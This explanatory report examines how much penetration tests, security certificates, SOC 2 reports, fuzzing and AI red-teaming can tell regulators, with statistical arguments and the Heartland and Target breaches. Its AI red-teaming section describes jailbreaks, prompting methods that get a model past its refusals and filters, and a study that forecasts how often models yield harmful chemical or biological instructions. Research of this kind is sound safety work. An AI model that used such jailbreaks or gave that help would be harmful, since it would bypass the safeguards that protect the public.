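# Point-in-time security testing as evidence of safety for regulators

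## Penetration tests, security certificates and AI red-teaming

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a defined system, within agreed limits of time and method, to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Companies commission these tests for their own use, but some also give the results to authorities such as bank supervisors and medical device regulators. Developers of generative AI now report on a related exercise, AI red-teaming. All of these tests are point-in-time, meaning that the testers examine one version of a system on particular dates and learn nothing directly about later versions or later attacks.

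Suppose a company reports to its regulator that outside testers spent two weeks on its customer portal and found nothing serious. How much the regulator learns from this depends on what the testers were looking for, what kind of attacker they were imitating, and which parts of the system the company let them test.

In security testing, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in how people set it up and run it, that someone could use to do what the owner does not permit. An attacker model describes the assumed opponent's knowledge, starting access and tools, and how long they can keep trying. The scope is the set of systems, attack types, access and time that the client allowed. In the example, the client may have let the testers attack the portal but not the payment server behind it, and told them to avoid anything that could take the portal offline. The testers may have played a stranger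 on the internet and never a disgruntled administrator. In that case, "nothing serious" means that the testers, acting as a stranger, found no serious vulnerability in the portal in two weeks using methods that did not risk taking it offline.

### How a penetration test runs

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides penetration testing into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the guide, also known as SP 800-115, for federal agencies, which by law must test their security at least once a year. Anyone may use it.

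In the planning phase, before any testing begins, the testers and the client's management agree on the rules, set the goals and put the approval in writing. This agreement, known as the rules of engagement, also defines the scope, so the client has already decided much of what the result can mean.

During discovery, the testers first find out which machines answer on the network, which ports are open on them, and what software, in what version, is listening behind each port. They also look up staff names and contact details on the company's websites, and sometimes go through its rubbish. Then they compare what they have found with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. A program makes this comparison much faster than a person, but a person can spot new or obscure flaws that the program misses.

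In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit each vulnerability they suspect, and if they succeed they have shown that it exists. A single success often gives them only partial control, such as an ordinary user's account on one server. They then use that access to return to discovery and attack again. According to Scarfone and colleagues, most penetration tests search for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would. The individual flaws can be mundane. An administrator may have left a default setting unchanged, or a web form may pass whatever a visitor types straight to the database, which executes any commands in it.

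Testers keep logs during every phase of the test, and at the end they write up the vulnerabilities, rate the risk and advise on repairs. A phrase like "nothing serious" refers to those ratings. A regulator who sees only the summary does not see the flaws they rated low, and several of those can add up to a serious one.

The testers' starting position also matters. In an outsider test, they get little more than a list of network addresses and have to find out the rest themselves. In an insider test, they start behind the firewall, typically with an ordinary employee's access, and try to gain an administrator's. A client who wants both usually has the outsider test done first, because testers who have already seen the inside can no longer realistically simulate an outsider's attack.

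Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that penetration tests are more constrained than real attacks. Testers often work to a narrow scope because time and money are short, while an attacker can take as long as the job needs. Clients rule out techniques that might crash a system, though attackers can still use them. Testers may also have to work only at certain hours, or stop before a step that would do damage. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a "snapshot". Because penetration tests are costly and carry some risk to the systems, they think one a year may be enough, with cheaper scanning in between. A company that follows this advice can truthfully file a clean report eleven months after the test, even if it has since rebuilt the system.

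### Scans, red-team exercises and bug bounties

People use "penetration test" loosely, and a regulator should check which exercise the company actually paid for.

The cheapest test is a vulnerability scan, in which a program probes the system and lists any responses that match the signatures of known flaws. A scan establishes only that a vulnerability may exist, whereas a penetration tester goes on to exploit it. Scanners raise many false alarms and miss many flaws, since they detect only those in their database. They also cannot detect that two minor flaws combine to make a major one, which, Scarfone and colleagues warn, may leave the assessor "falsely confident". ITPro's *What is penetration testing?* cites a finding from Veracode, an application security vendor, that automated scans missed 62% of the flaws that manual testers had found. Veracode has a commercial interest in the comparison,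 and the percentage leaves out any flaws that the human testers also missed. Still, its chief research officer, Chris Eng, gives a persuasive explanation. A scanner generally cannot check whether a page is restricted to the right users, because it does not have the company's rules about who may see what.

A red-team exercise is at the other end of the price range. A team plays a particular adversary against a whole organisation, including its staff and buildings, and pursues an objective such as reaching the payment system. This is close to what Scarfone and colleagues call covert testing, in which senior management knows about the attack but the IT staff do not. Sometimes a trusted third party stands by to keep the defenders from launching a full response to a test. The team has to move slowly to stay unnoticed, which makes the exercise expensive, but management sees how the organisation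 performs when nobody is on special alert. The team is trying to show what damage an adversary could do, and it normally gets in through the most elementary hole it can find. It does not check every control, so the exercise will not give a regulator a full inventory of weaknesses.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. It has no end date, so it can continue across product versions, which removes part of the point-in-time problem. But the company has little idea how hard anyone looked, so a month without reports may mean that there was little to find or that nobody was searching.

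### What a certificate covers

Compliance certification is a formal statement by an assessor that an organisation or product met a written standard. The assessor compares a sample of evidence with the standard and, if satisfied, has a certificate issued. To certify an organisation, the assessor usually reads policies, interviews staff and checks records, without attacking any systems. This can reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration that, as Scarfone and colleagues point out, testers are less likely to find.

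The best-known standard of this kind is ISO/IEC 27001. It covers information security management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that organisations use to handle risks to their information. The 2022 version includes 93 controls, or measures for limiting risk, in four groups: organisational, people, physical and technological. Certification is voluntary. ISO, the international standards body that maintains the standard with its sister body IEC, says that tens of thousands of organisations are certified and that certificates are meant to reassure regulators, among others.

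Certifiers follow a procedure from another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The International Accreditation Service (IAS), a body that approves certifiers, summarizes it in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021). The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they go on site, interview people, watch them work and sample the records. They record each departure from the standard as a nonconformity, and may not suggest its cause or a solution. People other than the auditors then decide whether to grant the certificate. Before they can grant it, the client must have fixed any major nonconformity, but needs only a plan for fixing a minor one. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in the third year, when it does a recertification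 audit. Every audit report must include a disclaimer that auditing is based on a sample of the available information.

Such a certificate is one means of assuring others that its holder runs a system for managing the matter in question, in line with its own policy and the standard, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Conformity Assessment* from ANAB, an American accreditation body. ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), which sets rules for certifiers of information security, allows a management system to cover a single section or function of an organisation. According to a note to its definition of "control", a control may not always have the intended or assumed effect. So a company can hold a genuine ISO 27001 certificate even if the product that concerns the regulator comes from a department outside the certified system, or a control within that system does not work.

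American service companies more often offer a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the scheme, and Blanco-Best (2022), in *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*, explained it to an advisory council on employee benefits on the institute's behalf. An accountant examines the company's controls and gives an opinion. In a Type I report, the opinion covers whether the company's description of its system was accurate and its controls were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and lists the tests and their results. Neither report is strictly a certificate, though people in the industry say "SOC 2 certified". The criteria fall into five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and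 a company can choose to be examined on security alone. The AICPA last revised these criteria in 2022, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, and in July 2025 updated the separate criteria for how a company describes its system.

A real Type II report shows how conditional such an opinion is. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a hosting company in Manchester from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025, in the security category. The auditor concluded that the controls operated effectively in all material respects, provided that the controls at Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ANS uses for hosting, and those on the customers' side also operated effectively. The auditor examined neither. ANS itself selected the applicable criteria and stated the controls. The auditor also warns that the conclusions may not hold in future, because conditions may change and staff may stop following the procedures. The opinion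 is dated 13 October 2025, more than ten weeks after the period ended.

Regulators are among the intended readers of SOC 2 reports, but AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) restricts the reports to parties who already understand the system, the risks to it and how it depends on suppliers and customers. By that standard, an official who cannot tell what Azure does for ANS should not rely on the auditor's opinion.

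Some security certificates cover one named version of a product, such as a chip or a payment terminal. A laboratory examines that version against written security requirements, and a certification body then issues the certificate. The laboratory may attack the product as part of its work, so certification can overlap with penetration testing. If the manufacturer changes the product, someone has to decide whether the old certificate still applies.

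The table leaves product certificates aside and compares a penetration test with the two common ways of certifying an organisation.

| | Penetration test | ISO 27001 certificate | SOC 2 Type II report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can these testers break in, within the scope? | Does the organisation run a security management system that meets the standard? | Did the company's stated controls work over the period? |
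| Who sets the criteria | The client and the testers, in the rules of engagement | ISO and IEC; the client proposes what the certificate should cover | The AICPA; the company picks the categories and states its controls |
| What the assessor examines | The running system, or a copy of it, under attack | Documents, interviews and observed work, by sample | The company's description of its system, and the controls in it |
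| What the result asserts | The testers exploited the flaws listed, and got no further within the scope | The management system conforms to the standard | In the auditor's opinion the controls operated effectively, provided suppliers and customers did their part |
| When it lapses | No expiry date; it loses value as the system and the attacks change | After three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits | No expiry date; the period is already over when the report appears |

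A regulator cannot substitute one of these kinds of evidence for another. A company with an excellent management system may have released a portal with a vulnerability last week. A portal may also have just withstood two weeks of attack even though nobody at the company is in charge of fixing the next vulnerability.

### What a test can validate

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, says organisations should treat a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance in their own processes for assessing and managing vulnerabilities, and should not rely on it as the main way of finding them. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* quotes this guidance, which compares a test to a financial audit. The finance team tracks income and spending every day, and outside auditors check whether the team's processes are good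 enough. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, a page about its scheme of standards for tests on government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure, gives the general public a simpler comparison, likening a test to a health check at the doctor's.

NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* lists the fairly routine processes involved: finding out what equipment and software the organisation owns, grouping it, detecting flaws, ranking them, making sure someone fixes them, and giving outside researchers a way to report more.

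If the audit comparison is taken seriously, the number of findings matters less than whether the company already knew about them. Testers at two firms might each report five serious flaws. One firm had already listed all five and set repair dates, while the other knew of none. The test reports look alike, but they are evidence of very different things. A regulator would therefore do well to ask for the company's own list of known flaws, dated the day before testing began, along with the test report. Without that list, a clean result is hard to interpret, because it could come from either a sound process or a narrow scope.

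Comparing penetration testing to a financial audit makes it look slightly better than it is. Financial auditors can check a company's books against bank statements, but penetration testers have no complete list of a system's vulnerabilities, so they cannot tell how many they have missed.

### AI red-teaming, security and safety

AI red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its safeguards. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists adopted it, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

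AI red-teaming borrows only loosely from security testing. In a security exercise, the team tries to gain access it is not supposed to have, and everyone can see whether it succeeded. AI red-teamers often have the same access as any customer. They type requests into a chat window and try to get past the safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. These include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A prompting method that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Deciding whether an answer is harmful enough to count often takes judgment. Repair also differs, because retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it responds to others. Some red-teamers do not imitate attackers at all and instead look for harmful answers that an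 ordinary user might come across by accident.

That last kind of work is more about safety than security, a distinction that also exists in older fields. Security is resistance to an attacker, while safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from any source. An infusion pump that delivers a triple dose because of a programming error is unsafe, even though no attacker was involved. A thief who copies the hospital's supplier invoices has breached its security without harming any patient. If someone can change the dose over the network, the security flaw is also a safety flaw. For a chatbot, a jailbreak test gives a regulator information about deliberate misuse but almost none about whether an honest user will get dangerously wrong advice on a medicine. Even for misuse, a test showing that someone can get past the filter doesn't show how often people will do so or how much harm would result.

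Testers who break in and record how they did it have proved that a flaw exists, and another tester can repeat the attack on the same version. Failing to break in is evidence that flaws are absent, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's detection power, which is the probability that it would have found a given kind of flaw if it were there. Two weeks of skilled attack on a small portal may have a good deal of detection power for common flaws. An afternoon with a scanner has very little for the kind of access error that Eng describes.

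There are three main views on what a regulator learns from a report that testers found nothing serious. The most sceptical is that tests can only refute a claim of safety, so a failure to break in leaves the claim unproven. Others hold that a test result can support the claim as part of a wider argument, formally called a safety case, that also covers what the testers left out. A third view is that regulators should spend less effort on the result of any single test and instead judge how the company finds and repairs its flaws from week to week. The NCSC already tells organisations to use their tests for a similar purpose.

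## What a test that finds nothing can establish

Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote the best-known statement of the sceptical view, that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. To show that a program has no bugs, a tester would have to account for every untested input.

Dijkstra knew he was exaggerating when he said that testing can never show the absence of bugs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts that, in the same essay, he discussed programs that accept only a limited set of inputs, all of which testers can run. Testers can try every setting of a heating controller with eight switch positions, but they cannot try every 20-character password on a login form, because there are more than 10^39 of them.

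For most systems that regulators deal with, then, a clean test still leaves room for some flaws. How much room matters, but statisticians can estimate it only under assumptions that often don't hold in security testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives. A tester sends it n requests, picking each one independently and at random from the kind of traffic the system will meet in use. Each request goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of

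(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right side is about −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could therefore fail up to 10,000 times a day without contradicting the test. The true number may well be zero, but the tester can't tell from 3,000 trials. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean trials, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

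Defining n is harder for a penetration test, because testers follow leads rather than send a countable number of interchangeable requests. One could treat the whole two-week test of the customer portal as a single trial, with "failure" meaning that a competent team breaks in. With n = 1 the approximation 3/n no longer works, but the equation itself gives p = 0.95. A single clean test therefore rules out only systems that such teams would break into more than 95% of the time. Ten clean tests by ten separate teams, all on the same version, would lower the bound to 26%.

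### Attackers choose their inputs

The rule of three assumes the trials are random and independent, and an attacker's requests are neither. Suppose a manufacturer has left a secret master password in a product's software. A tester could try random passwords for billions of years without success, and would conclude the failure rate was practically zero. An attacker who buys one unit, copies its software and finds the password can open every unit sold.

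The failure rate over random requests is useful for estimating accidental failures, but not the risk from deliberate attacks. Ordinary users do not search for inputs that will harm them, so a manufacturer can estimate how often an infusion pump will accidentally deliver the wrong dose by sampling from normal use and applying the rule. An attacker, however, learns from each failed attempt, and others can copy an attack once it works. The success rate for that attack may jump from almost zero to almost 100% on the day someone publishes it.

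The testers' own trials may not be independent either. If a red team sends a chatbot 3,000 prompts that are rewordings of 50 ideas, the result may be worth little more than 50 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 6%, not 0.1%.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can greatly improve their chance of success by persisting. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 0.1% per attempt, that is about 63% over 1,000 attempts and 95% over 3,000. So 3,000 clean trials cannot exclude a failure rate high enough to let in most attackers who make as many attempts as the tester did. Limiting attempts can therefore reduce the risk as much as improving the filter. If the company blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, the attacker's chance is about 1% per account,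 and the regulator would want to know how easily someone can open another hundred accounts.

### Detection power and prior odds

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, requires the probability before the test that the system had a serious flaw, and the probability that the test would detect such a flaw if it were present. It does not require a count of trials.

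Suppose 100 of 200 systems have a serious flaw, and a team with 80% detection power tests them all. The team finds the flaw in 80 systems and misses it in 20. If it raises no false alarms, the 100 sound systems also pass, so 20 of the 120 systems with a clean report (17%) have a serious flaw. With only 30% detection power, the team would miss 70 flawed systems, and 70 of the 170 clean reports (41%) would be wrong.

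In general, the odds of a flaw after a clean test equal the odds before the test multiplied by (1 − detection power). The table shows the results for different starting odds.

| Probability of a serious flaw before the test | After a clean test with 30% detection power | With 80% | With 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 44% | 17% |

A clean report from a weak test barely lowers the probability that a system is flawed. A clean report from a strong test lowers it considerably, but a system that was probably flawed to begin with remains a concern. A regulator who has only the test report knows neither the starting probability nor the strength of the test. The regulator has to estimate the starting probability from other evidence, such as the product's age and complexity and the record of similar products.

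Detection power is also hard to measure. One way is to plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the testers find, and researchers have measured something similar for people who attack language models. But if testers find eight of ten planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their detection power runs from about 44% to 97%. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, since whoever planted them had to think of them first. And detection power can be high for one kind of flaw and close to zero for another. For example, laboratories missed a flaw in certified security chips for years.

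Hiring a second team helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a flaw is as likely as not before testing, and each team has an 80% chance of detecting it, the probability of a flaw is 17% after one team finds nothing and about 4% after two independent teams find nothing. If the second team uses the same tools and checklist as the first, it will mostly miss what the first team missed, and the probability stays close to 17%.

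### Estimating what two teams missed

Biologists sometimes estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of flaws.

Suppose team A reports 20 flaws, team B reports 15, and 10 appear on both lists, so together they have found 25 different flaws. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If team B is equally good at finding the flaws that team A missed, its 15 findings should be about half of all the flaws, which makes about 30 in total (20 × 15 / 10). About five flaws would then remain undiscovered.

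The estimate is usually too low because teams tend to find the same easy flaws. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the teams look more thorough than they are. Suppose the product has another 30 flaws in its firmware, the low-level software that runs its hardware, and neither team knows how to examine firmware. The lists and the estimate of 30 would stay the same, but the true number would be 60.

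*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same effect in programs written in several versions. To make critical systems more reliable, engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions won't share bugs. In experiments, this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. This is partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly, so if version A fails on an input, version B is more likely to fail on it too.

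The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide the work so that their lists hardly overlap. If both teams find nothing, there is no estimate, because the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. A regulator can therefore learn more about what remains from two teams that each found a dozen flaws than from two clean reports.

### The limits for very high reliability

Engineers who build aircraft controls, railway signalling and nuclear protection systems have argued for decades about how much reliability a test can prove. The most often quoted reliability target for civil transport aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation.

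*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years. A satisfactory test would take even longer, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

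Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after its developers removed 23 bugs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

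Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayes' theorem. By their analysis, if an observer with no prior opinion about a program has watched it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is one half. An observer who wants even odds that the program will last a billion hours must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without failure. A strong prior belief would shorten the wait, but most of the observer's confidence would then come from that belief rather than from the test. In their example, someone who will test for only a thousand hours and wants even odds that the program will last a million must more or less believe that it will before testing begins.

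They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly matter for accidental failure, and ordinary testing will almost never reveal them. Some may matter a great deal for security, because an attacker can find them by reading the code.

Littlewood and Strigini's argument also counts against the view that regulators should judge a company's processes instead of its test results. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all of which met their reliability target. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, so the chance that the next product falls short is about 8%, far higher than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is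 optimistic, because the next product is never quite like the previous ones.

Testing can still support modest claims. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, which is feasible for many systems. The designers then have to achieve the remaining safety by other means, such as a separate protection system that works on a different principle.

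In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but after enough simulated hours, the main doubts are whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong can be trusted. The limit on what testing can prove depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, and they complained that people wrongly quoted them as having set a fixed one.

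Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose assigning any probabilities to design faults and think that doing so invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these engineers still have to argue that their preferred practices lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a claim about probabilities. The reply seems right, and it applies to security as well. A regulator who accepts a clean test has judged how likely the test was to find a flaw if one existed, even if no one wrote down a number.

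### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing is a form of security testing in which the trials can be counted. A fuzzer is a program that generates millions of inputs, feeds them to other software and checks for crashes. If it finds none, the software's owner wants to know the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input would trigger a bug.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology. A biologist sampling insects who has caught many species only once has probably missed many more, whereas one who has caught nearly every species dozens of times has probably missed few. Böhme treats each route that an input can take through the program's code as a species. The number of routes that the fuzzer has taken exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far, estimates the probability that the next input will take a new route. Because an undiscovered crash would also count as a new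 route, this probability is an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input will cause such a crash.

He ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 one-off routes, so the risk for the next input was at most 7 in a million. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95, and the bound had fallen to 0.8 in a million. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer still had not crashed the library.

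The rule of three would have given a much smaller upper bound after 12 hours, about 5 in 100 million. But the rule assumes that inputs are independent, and AFL alters earlier inputs that reached new parts of the code, so its chance of hitting a rare bug can rise as it runs. This also affects Böhme's method. After one day, he estimated that AFL had found 98% of the routes it could ever reach, leaving about 100, but it found roughly 300 more over the next six days.

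Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that this kind of error is systematic, because the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted level may have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer.

The standard estimator can also overstate the remaining risk when testers count small blocks of code instead of whole routes. One unusual input can reach hundreds of new blocks at once, and the estimator counts each of them separately. In one illustration from Lee and Böhme (2025), the estimated probability after the first input is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Their paper, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, proposes counting each input that reached something unique only once, however many blocks it reached. On eight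 real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth, and in a check against actual bugs the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. Because errors in both directions were found within a few years, it would be unwise to read a residual-risk figure more precisely than to the nearest power of ten.

The figure also applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, software that opens media files on many Linux desktops. Fuzzers had been running on it continuously for years when a GitHub security researcher audited it in December 2024 and found 29 new vulnerabilities.

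### Forecasting rare failures of language models

The scale problem is acute for developers of language models, who may test a model on a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would fail in a much larger deployment, even if it did not fail in the test.

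Language models answer partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply on the thousandth try. The probability that it gives the harmful answer to a particular request is called the elicitation probability. A model may refuse two requests when each is tried once, even though one would succeed once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. A tester who measures these probabilities learns much more from each request than one who only records pass or fail.

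In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. To predict how high these probabilities will go, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest from the test and convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare it is for a request to score that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest of many random values, gives reasons to expect a straight line. They extend the line to estimate how high the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000 would score.

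"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests a method for using a small set of requests to forecast the risk from a much larger set. For the test, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The paper tested several of Anthropic's models from 2024, mostly by measuring how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than reading thousands of answers. When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten.

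A factor of ten is a good result for forecasting something that never happened in the test. But 34% of the worst-request forecasts were too low, which would give a developer false reassurance. A simpler statistical method, which fits a curve to all the requests instead of the top ten, did worse and was too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when someone sends many different requests once each. If the requests have probabilities p1, p2, …, pn of producing a harmful answer, this chance is 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn), which is the earlier formula for repeated attempts with a separate probability for each one. The chance can be high even if each request is very unlikely to succeed. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 86%.

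The forecasts assume that requests in deployment are the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their requests to the model's answers, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of requests. Their method could therefore help a regulator judge what will happen when a great many people try the jailbreaks that testers already have, but it is much less help with jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

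### When the software or the attacks change

These calculations all apply to one version of a system. Suppose a clean test has lowered the probability of a serious flaw in the customer portal from 50% to 17%. The company releases an update every month, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a new serious flaw. If nobody finds and repairs any flaws in the meantime, the portal has about a 55% chance of containing at least one after a year. The regulator would then have less reason for confidence than before the test, even though the report is accurate about the version tested.

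A repair is also a change, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, so evidence from before the repair does not simply carry over. To regain confidence, engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. This matters because reports commonly list, say, five flaws and add that the company has fixed them all. If the testers came back only to confirm that their five attacks no longer work, nobody has tested the version now in use for anything else.

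Repeating the whole test after every change would be expensive and is sometimes unnecessary. If a company has kept the payment server separate from the portal, and can show that a change to the portal's layout cannot affect the server, the old result for the server still stands. Littlewood and Strigini accept such arguments only if the interactions between the parts are simple and well understood. The regulator then depends on the company's account of its design as well as on the test. It should at least ask which version the testers examined, which version is in use, and what changed between them.

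A test result can go out of date even if the software has not changed. Suppose that in March the testers had 80% detection power for flaws that attackers could exploit with the methods of the time, and that in October someone publishes a new method. The March test may have had no detection power for flaws that only the new method can exploit. In that case, multiplying the prior odds of such flaws by (1 − 0) leaves the odds unchanged, so the test provides no evidence about them. Checking the software's version number will not reveal this problem. Someone has to follow new attacks as they appear and work out whether the old test would have detected the flaws each one exploits.

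## Payment card security: certified companies that were breached

The payment card industry requires companies to renew their certificates and repeat their security tests often enough that neither should get very old. Thieves have still stolen tens of millions of card numbers from companies that had passed an assessment a few weeks earlier.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every company that stores, processes or transmits card data. Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council to maintain it. No US federal law requires compliance, although a few state laws refer to the standard. Instead, a shop has to prove its compliance to the bank that handles its card payments, and the bank has to prove its own to the card brands. The banks and brands therefore do much of what a regulator does in other industries.

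The PCI Security Standards Council published the current version of its *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), version 4.0.1, in June 2024. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026) reports that the council invited comments on it in June and July 2026 and that the version was still in force that September.

At a large company, an assessor from a firm on the council's approved list visits once a year, checks network and database settings, interviews employees and reports whether the company complies. Every three months, an approved scanning vendor runs an automated scan of the systems that the company exposes to the internet. The company needs a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change, and testers must repeat the test after the company fixes what they found. The tester need not be an approved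 assessor, according to Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing*, a vendor's guide. Companies that process cards for others must also check every six months that their card systems are still isolated from the rest of their network.

The card brands usually require the on-site audit only from merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year, though sometimes also from those with more than 1 million, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020). Smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security and buy the quarterly scans.

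### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for merchants, passed its assessment in April 2008. Heartland said that assessors had found it compliant in each of the past five years and that intruders entered its payment processing system in May. It reported the breach in January 2009. Electronic Payments International reported that potentially more than 100 million cards were compromised.

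A narrow scope is unlikely to explain this failure, because PCI DSS is meant to protect a card processor's payment system and the assessor should have examined it. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant service providers in March 2009 and put it on probation. After a new assessment, Visa agreed to list it again from 4 May, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2009) reported. MasterCard fined Heartland, alleging that it had responded badly when it first discovered the breach. Heartland called the fine "illegal".

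Target, one of the largest American retail chains, passed its payment card security assessment in September 2013. In November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it, along with the names and contact details of up to 70 million customers. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014), a report for the US Congress, put the company's costs by then at $61 million. Costs kept rising, and the payment company CardConnect cites a later press estimate of $252 million, which includes what banks spent on replacing cards.

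Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told the Senate about the September certificate but gave no details of the audit, Digital Transactions reported. His testimony therefore does not show which parts of the network the assessor had examined. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to test the network for weaknesses, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained an internal report on the results. According to the report, an attacker inside the network could have reached every cash register in every Target store unimpeded. Working barriers between the card systems and the rest of the network would have prevented this. Unless Target had removed such barriers in the weeks after certification, the assessor either did not check them properly or did not regard them as necessary.

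Trustwave had assessed both Heartland and Target. According to a *Star Tribune* article reposted on the funsec mailing list, at least six companies besides Target suffered breaches after Trustwave gave them clean reviews. Trustwave was the leading firm in the business, and a few of its clients would have had breaches even if its work had been excellent. To judge it fairly, one would need to know how many companies it passed that had no breach. Outsiders could not work this out because Visa and MasterCard kept the lists of merchants and their assessors secret. The Heartland and Target cases show that a company can have a huge breach within weeks of passing, but companies that pass may still be safer than companies that fail.

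### The reply that no compliant company has had a breach

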